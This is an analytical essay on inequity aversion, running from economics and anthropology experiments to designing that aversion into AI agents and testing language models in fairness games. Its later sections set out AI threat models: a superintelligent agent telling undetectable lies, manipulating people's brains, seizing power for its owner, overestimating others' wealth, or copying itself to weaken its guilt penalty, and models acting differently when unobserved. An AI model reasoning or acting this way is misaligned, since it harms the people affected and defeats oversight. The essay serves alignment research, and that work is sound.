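*Wigglers and the Willing* proposes having the same person divide money three times. The first division, between two strangers, shows the person's principle. The second, between themselves and a stranger, shows how much of that principle they will give up for money. The third, in a situation where they can plausibly deny being selfish, shows how much more they take when they have an excuse.

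### Whether better reasoning helps

A more capable reasoner might be better at inventing excuses or at seeing through bad ones. In Konow's model, skill at inventing excuses lowers m, the difficulty of self-deception, so the person takes more. Skill at noticing the flaws in one's own arguments has the opposite effect.

Some evidence suggests that better reasoning would make people less likely to justify keeping an unfair advantage. Grossman and Hua report that people avoid information more under time pressure, and that limited memory and short-sighted reasoning may explain a sizeable part of what looks like wilful ignorance. They also cite Exley and Kessler, who found that people make self-serving mistakes in confusing situations. A person who is less easily confused has fewer chances to make such mistakes. If players in a card game admit that it is unfair when the bias is blatant, someone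 who can detect subtler bias might admit it more often.

However, the coin tosses in Italy suggested that older children can be better at looking fair without being much fairer. Konow cites research in which the effects of reducing dissonance grew stronger over six months to a year, and suggests that people keep adding justifications. So even if thinking for another minute helps someone notice a bad argument, they may find a good one over the next year. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* adds that people can keep a biased belief much more easily when all their peers share it, and intelligence offers little protection against this.

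Better reasoning should help most with questions of fact, such as whether a game was rigged or what the other person gets. It helps less when people can choose among several reasonable principles. Suppose Ann invests £20 and receives £80, while Ben invests £10 at a less lucky rate and receives £20. Dividing the £100 equally gives each of them £50, dividing it by investment gives Ann about £67 and Ben £33, and letting each keep what they produced gives Ann £80 and Ben £20. If each chooses the principle that suits them best, Ann will claim £80 and Ben £50, which is more than the total, yet neither has made a mistake that better reasoning would correct.

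They need a reason to choose the principle before they know which side they are on, as did the plaintiffs and defendants who were assigned their roles later. A capable person could imitate this by asking what they would say in the other person's place, but only if they wanted to. Researchers could test whether ability makes people more honest by repeating Konow's experiment with students whose reasoning ability they had measured. If cleverer students mainly produce better excuses, they should be more generous than others to the stranger who shares their lucky rate.

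## Large stakes and power over others

Most of the unfair advantages people turned down in these experiments were worth a few sweets or dollars, far less than dominance over others could bring. A dominant person would also usually gain by taking from people, whereas most experiments test only whether people will share or refuse what an experimenter gives them.

### Larger sums

Theories of why people dislike having an unfair advantage make different predictions about large sums. In the Fehr–Schmidt model, multiplying every payoff by a thousand also multiplies the discomfort of being ahead by a thousand, so the model predicts that people will divide £10,000 in the same proportions as £10. If people instead follow a rule against unfair divisions, or want to think well of themselves, they should take a larger share once the prize is large enough.

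Larney, Rotella and Barclay (2019), in *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers*, combined 31 comparisons covering 3,233 adults who played for real money at different stakes. Dictators gave a smaller share when the stakes were higher, but the drop was only 0.145 standard deviations (interval 0.022 to 0.269). A standard deviation in these games is very roughly 30 percentage points of the stake, so the drop is about 4 points from an average gift of 28 per cent. In ultimatum games the stakes made almost no difference, perhaps because proposers with more to lose are more afraid of rejection. Even a selfish proposer fears rejection, so the dictator games are better evidence of internal restraint.

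The median "high" stake in the dictator games was only $20. Larney and colleagues found larger effects in studies that compared more widely separated stakes, though this pattern could be chance (two-sided p = 0.09). According to their fitted line, raising the stake a hundredfold would lower giving by 0.44 standard deviations, or about 13 points. If the line continued, average giving would reach zero above $100,000. But that figure is weakly supported, because only one of the dictator-game papers compared stakes at least a hundredfold apart.

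Leibbrandt and colleagues' experiment in Bangladesh compared stakes of about one day's wages and a hundred days' wages. People gave a much smaller share of the larger sum, by 1.1 standard deviations. In another version, participants could take money that started with the other person, and the larger sum made no detectable difference. People may be more firmly opposed to taking than committed to giving, but only about 20 people faced the high stakes in each version.

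In *Hyper-altruistic behavior vanishes with high stakes* (2021), 516 people committed to donating part of a lottery prize of €5, €100 or €1,000 before they knew whether they had won. The donated fraction fell as the prize rose, but people still promised about 20 per cent of the €1,000 prize, which was roughly a month's pay for someone their age. The proportion who promised exactly half hardly changed. This is encouraging, although people find it easier to promise part of a prize they will probably not win than to give away money they already have.

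In *Are People Generous When the Financial Stakes Are High?* (2023), Dwyer, Brady and colleagues studied 200 adults in seven countries who each received $10,000 from a pair of wealthy donors. On average, the recipients spent over $6,400 on purchases that benefited other people, including nearly $1,700 in charitable donations. Half had to share their spending decisions on Twitter and half had to keep them private. The researchers had predicted that publicity would make people more generous, but the two groups spent similar amounts on others.

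The experiment is good evidence that generosity can survive a thousandfold increase in the stakes, but weaker evidence about discomfort at being ahead. Money spent on others can include a family holiday or a present for a friend, and donations to charity, at about 17 per cent, were close to what people give away in an ordinary dictator game. Even the private group had the researchers as an audience. The recipients had also answered an advertisement on TED's social media channels and had to spend everything within three months, according to Big Think. Receiving a large gift from strangers may have put them in an unusually generous mood.

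High stakes probably reduce costly refusals more than they reduce giving, because someone who gives away a fifth of a large sum keeps the rest, while someone who refuses an unfair division gets nothing. *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, by Andersen and colleagues, reports an experiment in north-east India with stakes of up to 20,000 rupees, or about 200 days' wages. As the stakes rose, the rate at which responders rejected low offers fell almost to zero.

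Those responders rejected offers that left them behind, which people generally dislike more than being ahead. If they stop refusing when the sums are large, people offered a large unfair advantage will probably accept it too. The finding also suggests that external restraints may weaken when stakes are large, because people will put up with very unequal treatment if their small share is still worth a lot to them.

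### Taking what someone else has

A dictator who takes the other person's money comes closer to dominance than one who keeps the whole of a gift from the experimenter, because taking leaves the other person with less than they had, without their consent. Keeping the gift is ungenerous, but it leaves them no worse off than before. Even taking, however, involves no threat, and the victim has no chance to resist.

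Nicholas Bardsley (2008) and John List (2007) independently changed the dictator game so that dictators could take as well as give. In List's *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, students at the University of Maryland began with $10 as dictators or $5 as recipients. In the first version, dictators could only give, up to $5. In the second they could also take $1, and in the third they could take all $5. The fourth version also let dictators take all $5, but both people had earned their money by sorting mail for half an hour.

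| Version | Dictators who gave something | Average transfer to recipient | Recipient's final share of the $15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving only | 71% | $1.33 | 42% |
| Could take $1 | 35% | $0.33 | 36% |
| Could take $5 | 10% | −$2.48 | 17% |
| Could take $5, money earned | 6% | −$1.00 | 27% |

In the Fehr–Schmidt model, anyone with a β above 1/2 gives $2.50, which leaves both people with $7.50, and should do the same when taking is allowed. The same proportion of people should therefore give in the first three versions. Most of those who gave in the first version must have had some other motive. List suggests that people who can only give infer that the experimenter expects a gift, and that giving nothing then looks completely selfish. Once they can take $5, leaving the money alone looks decent, and so does taking only $4.

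Gaining power gives a person more options, including some very bad ones. If people judge their own conduct by how much worse it could have been, a ruler who could confiscate everything may feel that confiscating half shows restraint.

Abraham and Krčál (2026), in *Dictator Giving When Recipients Can Opt Out*, found a similar effect among students in the Czech Republic. When dictators could only give, 64 per cent gave something, compared with 42 per cent of those who could also take (p = 0.057). The option to take also lowered what dictators thought recipients expected, from a gain of about €1 to a loss of about €0.70. A guilt-averse person who believes that recipients expect a loss would feel freer to take, because taking would disappoint them less.

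Abraham and Krčál also let some recipients decide whether to enter the game. When recipients entered voluntarily, allowing dictators to take reduced the proportion of givers only from 50 to 43 per cent. Abraham and Krčál suggest that the option to take matters less in this case, but the drop was not significantly different from the one seen when chance assigned the recipients. It was smaller because fewer people gave when taking was forbidden, not because more gave when it was allowed. Recipients who knowingly put themselves in a dictator's power were treated no better than those placed there by chance.

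Other experiments keep the possible outcomes the same and change only who holds the money at the start. *Taking games* (Flage, 2024) combined 39 such studies. When the money started with the dictator, dictators gave away 27.5 per cent on average. When it started with the recipient, dictators left the recipient 35.5 per cent. Tests for publication bias found no sign of it, and the difference was larger when people had earned the money.

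These results are consistent with List's. In his experiment, the option to take made more selfish outcomes possible. In the studies Flage combined, dictators could reach the same divisions by giving or by taking, but some were less willing to reach the selfish ones by taking. Flage also describes an experiment by Korenok and colleagues in which most dictators preferred a game of giving to a game of taking with the same possible payoffs, and would give up a substantial part of their money to avoid taking.

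A dislike of inequality cannot explain this preference, because the two games can end in the same inequality. People seem to have a separate reluctance to harm others or take what belongs to them. This reluctance would restrain an agent from seizing other people's possessions, but would do little to stop it from claiming things that nobody owns yet. It could even protect a dominant person, since others may hesitate to take back what he holds. The reluctance is also fairly weak, since dictators still took almost two-thirds of the other person's money on average.

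### One robber and sixteen victims

Powerful people can often take a little from each of many others. Alós-Ferrer, García-Segarra and Ritschel (2022) studied this in *Generous with individuals and selfish to the masses* with 640 students, half of whom could rob a group. According to *Selfish to the Masses*, the researchers' own account, each robber could anonymously take half of what 16 other people had earned in the experiment, or about €100. They could also take a third, a tenth or nothing.

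More than half of the robbers took the maximum, and almost none took nothing. Yet the same people were about as generous as usual in dictator, ultimatum and trust games with one other person. We can therefore infer little about how someone will treat a large group from how fairly they treat individuals.

The University of Zurich's summary attributes the result partly to inequality aversion itself, since taking about €6 from each of 16 people changes the gap with each person by less than taking €100 from one person would. Under the Fehr–Schmidt threshold for groups, only someone with a β above about 0.94 would refuse to rob all 16.

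But the robbers also stood to gain much more than people do in an ordinary dictator game, so either the number of victims or the amount of money could have weakened their restraint. An experiment could separate the two by letting some people take €100 from one person and others take a total of €100 from 16 people. If the number of victims matters more than the money, people should rob the single victim less.

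### Leaders who can pay themselves

Using power over other people may change how someone thinks about their own share. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) randomly made some participants leaders, who set their own pay and their followers' pay. Leaders could raise their own pay by choosing options that cost their followers more than the leaders gained.

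In the first study, with 478 participants, leaders abused their position more often when they had more followers and more freedom to choose. Because chance decided who led, the result cannot be due to greedy people seeking power. However, leaders with more followers and more options may also have more to gain, and List's experiment suggests that adding a very selfish option can make a fairly selfish one look moderate. The study therefore doesn't show that power made leaders care less about fairness.

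The second study followed 240 participants over time. Those who scored higher on a measure of honesty were less corrupt at first, but their honesty did not protect them from corruption as they continued to lead. This is a reason to be cautious about every experiment in which people make only one choice.

Bendahan and colleagues found that corruption was highest among leaders who had both a lot of power and high levels of testosterone, a hormone that researchers have linked to the pursuit of status. They measured the hormone rather than changing it, so something else about those leaders could explain the difference. Zak and colleagues (2009) gave 25 men testosterone and a placebo on different occasions. In the ultimatum game, the men were 27 per cent less generous on testosterone. But in 2010 Eisenegger and colleagues found that women given testosterone made fairer offers than women given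 a placebo. Proposers in the ultimatum game may make fair offers to avoid a humiliating rejection, so we can't learn much from either result about how the hormone affects someone whose decisions nobody can reject.

Mead and colleagues (2018) propose that power corrupts some people by making them more narcissistic, and in particular making them feel entitled to more than others. If so, power could remove the discomfort without weakening any dislike of unfairness. A leader who believes leaders deserve a bonus sees nothing unfair in taking one, just as players in dictator games who had earned their money saw little reason to share it.

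However, Li, Xu and Wang found that people minded being ahead only when they had made the division themselves. Being responsible for an unfair result may therefore increase discomfort at first, even if holding power for longer reduces it. Researchers could test this by measuring β in the same people before they lead a group, soon after they start and several weeks later. Measuring how much each person wants to dominate others would also show whether those keenest to lead mind being ahead the least.

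### Smaller gaps with the same people on top

The dictator game measures whether people will share money, but not whether they will share control over the division. A dictator who gives away half of the money has still made the decision alone. Someone could therefore strongly dislike unequal payoffs and have no objection to deciding everyone's payoffs indefinitely.

Xie and colleagues (2017), in *Rank reversal aversion inhibits redistribution across societies*, found a related limit on people's dislike of inequality. They asked participants whether to transfer money from the richer of two other people to the poorer one. Participants were less willing to do so when the transfer would put the poorer person ahead, even if it narrowed the gap. For example, moving £2 from someone with £5 to someone with £2 leaves them with £3 and £4, which reduces the gap from £3 to £1 but reverses their ranks.

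Someone who cared only about the size of the gap would approve of that transfer. Many people evidently also think that people who start ahead should not end up behind, perhaps because they see the starting order as a kind of entitlement. A society of such people might tax its rulers heavily but leave them in power.

These participants were deciding about others and had no rank of their own to protect. People at the top would probably object to losing their place at least as much as onlookers do, but that is an inference. If so, a dominant person who feels uncomfortable about a large lead can relieve the discomfort by giving away money while keeping the power that produced the lead. The money would still help the people who get it, but it might also make them less inclined to resist, so the dominant person's discomfort about wealth could weaken the check that others place on their power.

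### How foragers stay equal

Many hunter-gatherer groups have no formal leaders and share food widely. In *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), the anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued that people are inclined to dominate others but also resent being dominated, and that foragers stay equal because those who would otherwise be subordinates join together against anyone who tries to rise above them. He called this a reverse dominance hierarchy, since the group as a whole dominates its strongest members. Boehm disagreed with some researchers who had taken foragers' equality as a sign that people naturally prefer it.

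On this account, the restraint comes from other people. Boehm later suggested that it could become partly internal over many generations, because groups that punished or killed bullies would have favoured people with enough self-control to avoid provoking the group. But self-control that evolved this way may depend on people expecting to be punished.

Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden (2025), in *Egalitarianism is not Equality*, started a new debate by arguing that researchers should stop defining egalitarian societies by equality. They point out that supposedly egalitarian groups are often unequal in leadership, gender, reproduction and other respects. They instead define an egalitarian society as one whose circumstances let most people secure their own resources, status and autonomy. In their view, relative equality comes from many people defending their own interests, for example by demanding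 shares of food, humbling boasters or moving to another camp.

This leaves room for some people to do much better than others. Meliou and Ramoglou argue in *Egalitarianism is not uniform*, a commentary on the article, that favourable circumstances do not give everyone the same opportunities, because people's overlapping social positions affect how well they can use those circumstances. If so, levelling protects those who can make demands or find allies, and may fail the people who most need protection.

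Some recent evidence supports Boehm's emphasis on coalitions. Stibbard-Hawkes (2025) analysed 666 observations of four African hunter-gatherer groups and found that coalitions help to suppress attempts at hierarchy. But ethnography may underestimate internal restraints, because records of what happens to people who overstep show external ones, and someone who never tries to dominate others leaves no incident to record.

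### What the Hadza do in private

The Hadza of northern Tanzania share much of the food they gather and hunt, yet in private games that the anthropologist Frank Marlowe ran in 1998 and 2002, they gave little compared with people in other societies. Participants could not take anything in these games, although asking for food and taking it are an ordinary part of Hadza sharing.

In *The 'I' in Egalitarianism*, Smith, Stibbard-Hawkes and colleagues (2025) let 117 Hadza adults give food to a campmate or take food from one. Each participant sat away from camp with a photograph of themselves and a face-down photograph of an unidentified campmate (Dolan 2026, *Self-interest, not spontaneous generosity, drives equality among Hadza hunter-gatherers*). Twelve tokens stood for portions of dried banana chips. A coin toss decided whether the participant started with eight tokens and the campmate with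 four, or the other way round. The participant could then move the tokens however they liked.

Of the people who started ahead, 40.9 per cent gave some tokens away and 30 per cent took even more. Of those who started behind, nearly 59 per cent took tokens, often more than they needed to draw level. The most common choice overall was to take everything. The resulting divisions resembled the equality of real Hadza food sharing only when people took from someone who had more.

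Smith and colleagues conclude that a private preference for fairness need not explain why foragers share. That seems right, and it supports Boehm's view that much of the restraint comes from other people. But the results are also consistent with some internal restraint. The students in List's experiment started with the same two-to-one advantage and could also take everything, and only 10 per cent of them gave anything away. The Hadza were about four times as likely to give. This comparison is rough, because the Hadza were dividing banana chips rather than dollars, and people may be kinder to a campmate than to a student they have never met.

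The participants who took everything may also have been less selfish than they looked. They were going back to a camp where others would ask for some of the chips, so they could expect to share them later. Researchers would have to track the food after the game to find out how much the participants kept.

Hadza generosity also changes with the group. Science News' *The way hunter-gatherers share food shows how cooperation evolved* reports that when people moved between camps, the amount of honey they gave to a common pot followed the norms of their current camp rather than a stable personal tendency. If a strong internal restraint governed how much they gave, their contributions should have changed less from camp to camp.

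### Power that nobody has tested

Fehr and Charness note that people have sacrificed money for others in experiments with stakes of up to $10,000. No participant in these experiments held unchecked power over thousands of people for years, and it would be wrong to run an experiment that gave someone such power. Any conclusion about how people would use it must therefore be extrapolated, and there are reasons to expect both more and less restraint than in the laboratory.

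One reason to expect more restraint is that money matters less to people who already have a lot of it. Someone with £1 billion gives up little comfort by declining another million, so even mild discomfort might be enough to stop them. This argument works less well for power, because a ruler with one remaining rival may care more about defeating that rival than about any earlier victory.

People who hold great power are also a selected group. Political and business leaders usually have to want the position and beat others to it, whereas experimenters choose leaders by lot. If people who dislike being ahead drop out of these contests early, the winners will mind being ahead less than the average person does, even if holding power changes no one.

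Some people have nonetheless given up great power. George Washington resigned as commander of the American army in 1783, when he might have tried to keep control of the country. But he resigned in public, and Congress and the nation admired him for it, so we can't tell from his example what he would have done if nobody could have known he had a choice.

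## Building the aversion into an artificial agent

Designers can choose at least some of an artificial agent's motives, whereas nobody can choose the motives of the people who gain power. Designers could try to copy whatever makes some people refuse an unfair advantage, and make it stronger or less dependent on being watched.

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Steven Byrnes (2026) considers a broader version of this idea. Byrnes, who works on AI safety at the research organisation Astera, is concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do almost any intellectual work people can. He reasons that if people can be kind and follow norms, a machine with sufficiently human-like motives could too. He would leave out human traits that an AGI doesn't need, such as bloodlust and teenage angst.

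### Sympathy and approval as rewards

Byrnes expects AGI to learn by reinforcement, meaning it tries things, receives a numerical reward and comes to prefer whatever earned more. He thinks the brain works similarly. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), he divides the brain into a part that learns during life and a part that issues innate rewards, such as one for eating when hungry. He believes some of these rewards underlie compassion, spite and the sense of fairness.

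In *Social drives 1* (November 2025), Byrnes describes Sympathy Reward, which makes it pleasant to see a friend happy and unpleasant to see them suffer. Approval Reward is the same reaction when the friend is thinking about you. According to *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (December 2025), people also feel Approval Reward when they only imagine what their friends would think, and so take pride in following norms when nobody is watching. When building an artificial agent, Byrnes would probably leave out the rewards that make people enjoy an enemy's suffering or pick fights, though he worries that a machine without spite might be worse at understanding people who feel it.

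Some researchers think a machine might acquire such feelings without anyone adding them. Beren Millidge (2023), in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, argues that a system which learns to predict its own rewards will tend to react to other people's situations as if they were its own. Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* that brains easily attach different feelings to similar things, such as tofu and feta, and that a learning system would soon learn that someone else's pain doesn't hurt it. If Byrnes is right, an agent trained by reinforcement will have no social restraint unless its designers build it in, and he says nobody yet knows how to do that.

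Neither Sympathy Reward nor Approval Reward is an aversion to being ahead. Sympathy Reward depends on how other people feel, not on how much they have compared with the agent, so it gives the agent no reason to avoid ruling over contented people. Byrnes worries that sympathy alone could lead a very powerful AI to strap everyone to tables and keep them on heroin. He counts on Approval Reward to prevent this by making the agent respect what people want.

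Byrnes is unsure whether Approval Reward would survive a great imbalance of power. When he is tempted to lie, he imagines being caught and feeling ashamed. A much more intelligent agent could think of lies that nobody would ever detect, so it might have nothing to restrain it. It could even alter people's brains to make them admire it. On the other hand, Byrnes dislikes being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind, and he openly disagrees with people who will think less of him for it. He concludes that he cares mainly about being honest and only partly about appearing honest.

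This is one person's introspection, and people are poor judges of their own motives. The private choices of children and adults are better evidence, and they also suggest that people keep some restraint when no one is watching, though much less. Byrnes cites Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore as a leader who stayed "pretty sane and humble" during 30 years in power. That example is even weaker evidence, because Lee had to win elections and his government detained opponents without trial.

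Byrnes thinks pride in one's virtues can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if designers set it up correctly. In a comment on his December 2025 post, he says he has "strong concerns" that Approval Reward won't work in AGI. His favourite plan is an AGI that loves finding the truth and discusses the options with people, but he expects even this to fail.

In the same discussion, Byrnes suggests that people seek dominance mainly because of a drive separate from the desire for approval. Designers could leave that drive out of an agent, but the agent would still need some restraint. Almost any long-term goal would give it a reason to gain resources and stop others from interfering, whether or not it enjoys being in charge.

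### Guilty agents and envious ones

Researchers have already built a dislike of inequity into much simpler agents. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes and colleagues (2018) adapted the Fehr–Schmidt model for agents that learn by playing video games together. Each agent's reward at each step is:

uᵢ = rᵢ − [α / (n − 1)] × Σ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − [β / (n − 1)] × Σ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)

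Here rᵢ is the reward agent i has just earned in the game, and eᵢ is a running total of its rewards. At each step the program shrinks the old total by a fixed fraction and adds the new reward, so older rewards count for less. Without this running total, an agent would seem far ahead whenever it scored a moment before the others.

The researchers call agents with only the β term "guilty" and agents with only the α term "envious". These nicknames refer to terms in a formula and are not evidence of whether the agents feel anything.

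The agents played two games, which Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) describe in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*. In both, an agent earns 1 point for each apple it picks and can give up 1 point to fine another agent 50 points.

- In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a polluted river. Cleaning earns nothing, so each agent does best if the others do it.
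- In Harvest, apples grow back faster when there are other apples nearby, and never return to a patch that agents have stripped bare. Each agent gains by picking quickly, but the group does better if everyone holds back.

Guilty agents solved the problem in Cleanup without fining anyone. A guilty agent that picks apples while others clean gets ahead and immediately receives a penalty, which pushes it to try something else, such as cleaning. Envious agents didn't help in this game. In Harvest, envious agents preserved more apples by fining those who got ahead, though the fines wasted a huge amount of the group's earnings. Guilt made little difference there, because being ahead is only a rough sign that an agent is picking too fast. If all the agents strip the orchard at the same speed, none is ahead, so none receives the guilt penalty.

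An agent must hold back to avoid dominating others, as it must in Harvest, where guilt did little to produce restraint. Dominance differs from Harvest in one important way, which is that an agent that seizes power gets ahead of the others. But several powerful agents could exploit everyone else at the same rate and feel no guilt if they compared themselves only with each other.

Another weakness is that old rewards fade from the running total, so an agent that took a fortune long ago and now earns no more than anyone else counts as hardly ahead. Although the formula discourages an agent from taking such a fortune, it does not discourage the agent from keeping it.

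Guilty agents also had to make up a large part of the population to succeed, because others could exploit them. This is a serious problem if restraint is voluntary, since a company that builds a restrained agent may leave more for other companies' unrestrained agents to take.

Later researchers have used inequity-averse agents as a standard to beat. Wei and colleagues combined fairness with altruism, so that an agent values other agents' rewards as well as equality. Their agents earned more in total and shared it more equally than either selfish or inequity-averse agents. For two agents, the formula is:

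u = (a × own^ρ + (1 − a) × other^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The parameter a sets how selfish the agent is, and ρ sets how much weight it gives to equality. When ρ is 1, the agent considers only a weighted sum of the two rewards, and as ρ falls it gives more weight to whoever has less. Wei and colleagues also apply the formula to expected future rewards, whereas the agents of Hughes and colleagues consider only rewards already received. This should help with restraint, since an agent that can foresee an unfair lead has a reason not to create it.

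### A guilt weight fitted to people

Designers usually set the strength of such terms by trial and error. Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, tried to take it from human data instead. They used records of 40 people who had chosen between a safe payment and a gamble, sometimes for themselves and a partner, and had regularly rated their happiness. Mehta and Shah estimated how much worse people felt about a partner's bad result when they had made the choice themselves than when the partner had. The difference was 1.118, which became the weight on guilt in a similar game for two learning agents:

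reward = own payoff − w × max(expected value of the gamble − partner's payoff, 0)

The agent incurs the penalty only after choosing the gamble. People in the original experiment chose the safe option for themselves and a partner 48.4 per cent of the time.

| Guilt weight w | Safe choices |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10.1% |
| 0.5 | 15.0% |
| 1 | 39.8% |
| 1.118, from human data | 45.9% |

The close match with people is probably a coincidence. The standard error of the weight is 7.39, so the data are compatible with anything from about −13 to 16, and the estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.44). The units also don't match, because Mehta and Shah measured the weight in points of happiness per bad result and then multiplied it by a shortfall in money. If people had rated their happiness from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 100, the weight would have been about 0.11, and the agents would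 presumably have chosen safely between 10 and 15 per cent of the time. Mehta and Shah also trained each version only once, and a different random start might have changed the ranking.

The experiment shows that a guilt term can make agents much more careful with a partner's money. But the term penalises an agent for leaving its partner with less than the gamble was worth on average, not for being ahead. This is close to what economists call guilt aversion, with the average result standing in for what the partner expects. The agent is therefore penalised when both lose the gamble, even though neither is ahead, while if both win it can end up far ahead with no penalty.

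### Language models in the same games

Large language models learn mainly by imitating human text, so they might pick up some of the aversion without anyone designing it in. Byrnes agrees that they behave in some ways as if they had Approval Reward, though he doubts that such models will ever become AGI.

In *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025) had Gemma-7B, a small Google model, play the ultimatum game with sums from 2 to 10, a hundred times each. From its average offers they estimated a β of about 0.54, well above the human mean of about 0.33. Its α, at about 0.45, was lower than its β because it accepted almost any offer above zero. Fehr and Schmidt assumed the reverse for people. A model like this would restrain itself more than most people do, but would do little to restrain others.

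Ultimatum offers are a poor way to measure β, the strength of someone's aversion to being ahead, because a selfish proposer who fears rejection will also make generous offers. In the Fehr–Schmidt model, everyone with a β above 1/2 offers half, so offers close to half can't distinguish a β of 0.54 from one of 0.9. This matters because 0.54 is only just enough to stop someone from taking from one other person, and not enough in a group of three.

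Newer models differ widely in how often they cooperate. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that four leading Claude models from Anthropic cooperated between 69 and 71.5 per cent of the time, while the two newest small models from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, cooperated between 1.5 and 6.3 per cent of the time. The company that made a model explained more of the variation than the model's size, generation or ability to reason. Restraint in these games therefore seems to depend largely on how a company trains its models, and a company could remove it as easily as it added it.

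Anthropic's models also offered 40 to 50 per cent in ultimatum games. In games where two players each demand a share and both get nothing if the demands add up to more than the total, the models asked for only 32 to 41 per cent. Two such models playing each other would leave at least 18 per cent unclaimed. This may be caution rather than fairness, since a player who asks for less is less likely to end up with nothing.

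*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found that no model matched human giving in the dictator game. In the prisoner's dilemma, people typically cooperate 20 to 50 per cent of the time, while every model either cooperated far more often or never cooperated. In games where players pay into a shared fund, people tend to contribute less as the rounds go on, but seven of eleven models ended up contributing more. Results from human experiments are therefore a poor guide to what a particular model will do.

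Models can also be very strict about unfairness between others. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) had four older models watch one player divide 30 points with another, and let the models give up points to punish the divider. People punished more as the division became more unfair and less as punishing took more points. The models hardly ever punished an equal split, but punished a 16–14 split about as readily as a 20–10 one, and were less affected than people by how many points it took. This looks more like a rule against unequal splits than an aversion that grows with the inequality. The study tested reactions to other players' greed, not to an advantage the model itself held.

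### Whether the answers predict conduct

A model gives up nothing when it divides imaginary money fairly. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) acknowledges this problem. The researchers gave models the same instructions as human participants, including the promise of a lottery, but the lottery had no consequences for the models. They suggest that defining suitable incentives is an important task for future research. Experiments could instead let models divide something they need for their work, such as computing time.

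Models' training data also includes a lot of text about these games. A model that recognises the dictator game may give the answer it associates with a fair person, then behave differently when the same choice comes up during a long task. Even among people, β measured in one game poorly predicted the same person's choices in other games.

A model's generosity can change completely with context. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude could share 30 cents with someone who had either used statistics about groups to judge individuals or treated the groups as equal. Claude always gave exactly 15 cents to people who had treated the groups as equal and nothing to the others. No single β can describe this, since giving half requires a β of at least 1/2 and giving nothing requires a β of at most 1/2. The median amounts people gave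 matched Claude's in both cases, but individuals varied. Claude's sharing seems to have depended on whether it approved of the recipient, and a powerful agent might well disapprove of those who resist it.

A model may also choose an equal split by mistake or at random. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) addresses this problem by estimating a model's preferences and errors together. The method includes a weight on inequality that ranges from −1, for a model that seeks it, to 1, for one that avoids it. But this weight applies to the size of the gap regardless of who is ahead, so on its own it can't distinguish guilt from envy.

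The most important test of whether an aversion restrains models from within is whether they share less when they believe nobody is watching. In the experiments on reputation and emotion, researchers told the models that everything was anonymous and gave the other players names such as "Anonymous43", in case the models had learned people's concern for reputation. Since every model was told this, the experiments can't show what difference it made. *SODE* (2026), a set of tests for language-model agents, varies how observable the agents' choices are in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Researchers could do the same in a dictator game by telling some models that their choices will be published and others that no one will see them.

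Even then, a model that shares equally in both cases may not believe what it reads, because companies can usually see what their models write and a capable model may know this. Researchers had the same difficulty with people. A more convincing test would hide an opportunity to take more than a fair share inside ordinary work, so that the model would have no reason to think it was being tested.

### What the agent would have to measure

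In the apple games, every agent receives exact figures for how much the others have earned. Outside such games, an agent must estimate how much other people have, and it can lower the penalty by overestimating. Suppose an agent with a β of 0.6 has £10 and a person has £2. Keeping everything is worth 10 − 0.6 × 8 = 5.2 to the agent, and splitting the £12 equally is worth 6, so it shares. If the agent believes that the person also has £10, keeping everything is worth 10, so it keeps everything.

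Byrnes expects sympathy to have this problem. Because other people's suffering is unpleasant to think about, Sympathy Reward gives a person a motive to help, but also a motive to look away, to see the sufferer as an enemy or as unimportant, or to decide that they are doing fine. He is more puzzled that people ever pay attention to a suffering friend than that they sometimes don't. An agent penalized for being ahead would have the same incentives, much like the people who chose not to learn what their partner would get.

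Designers could keep the estimate out of the agent's control by having a separate system make it. The agent could still influence the information that system receives, for instance by persuading people to say they are satisfied. The separate system would also go out of date. Byrnes points out that if designers keep correcting it with new examples, a clever agent may eventually find cases where the examples and the intended meaning differ. If they stop correcting it, it will misjudge situations nobody foresaw. He finds both options unattractive, but notes that the same dilemma applies to human values.

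It is also unclear what an artificial agent's own share would be. An apple-picking agent has a score, but a language model doing someone's accounts has no income to compare with theirs. An agent that seized a country for its owner might keep nothing for itself, and so feel no guilt. To prevent this, designers would have to count the agent's gains for the people it serves as well as for itself.

### Who counts as a peer

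Somebody must also decide whom the agent compares itself with. People seem to have innate ways of recognising other people, such as by face or voice, but Byrnes notes that the resulting circle of concern varies between cultures and can shift to suit a person's interests. An AGI may care about people as little as most of us care about bacteria if its circle is too narrow, or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears if it is too wide. Byrnes leans towards tuning an AGI to care about people specifically, and trusting people to look after animals.

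Unlike people, artificial agents can be copied, and copying can weaken their restraint. Suppose an agent with a β of 0.6 has 10 units and the only other person has none. Keeping everything is worth 10 − 6 = 4, and an equal split is worth 5, so the agent shares. Now suppose it makes nine copies of itself, each with 10 units of its own. The average gap between the agent and the ten others falls from 10 to 1, so keeping everything is worth 10 − 0.6 = 9.4, even though the person still has nothing. Designers could avoid this by comparing the agent only with people, though a large human population would weaken restraint too.

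### Restraint without partners

People often seem to restrain themselves to protect their reputation. In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025), groups of people playing a version of Cleanup contributed substantially more when members could identify one another. Learning agents also cooperated more when they were given a motive to care about reputation.

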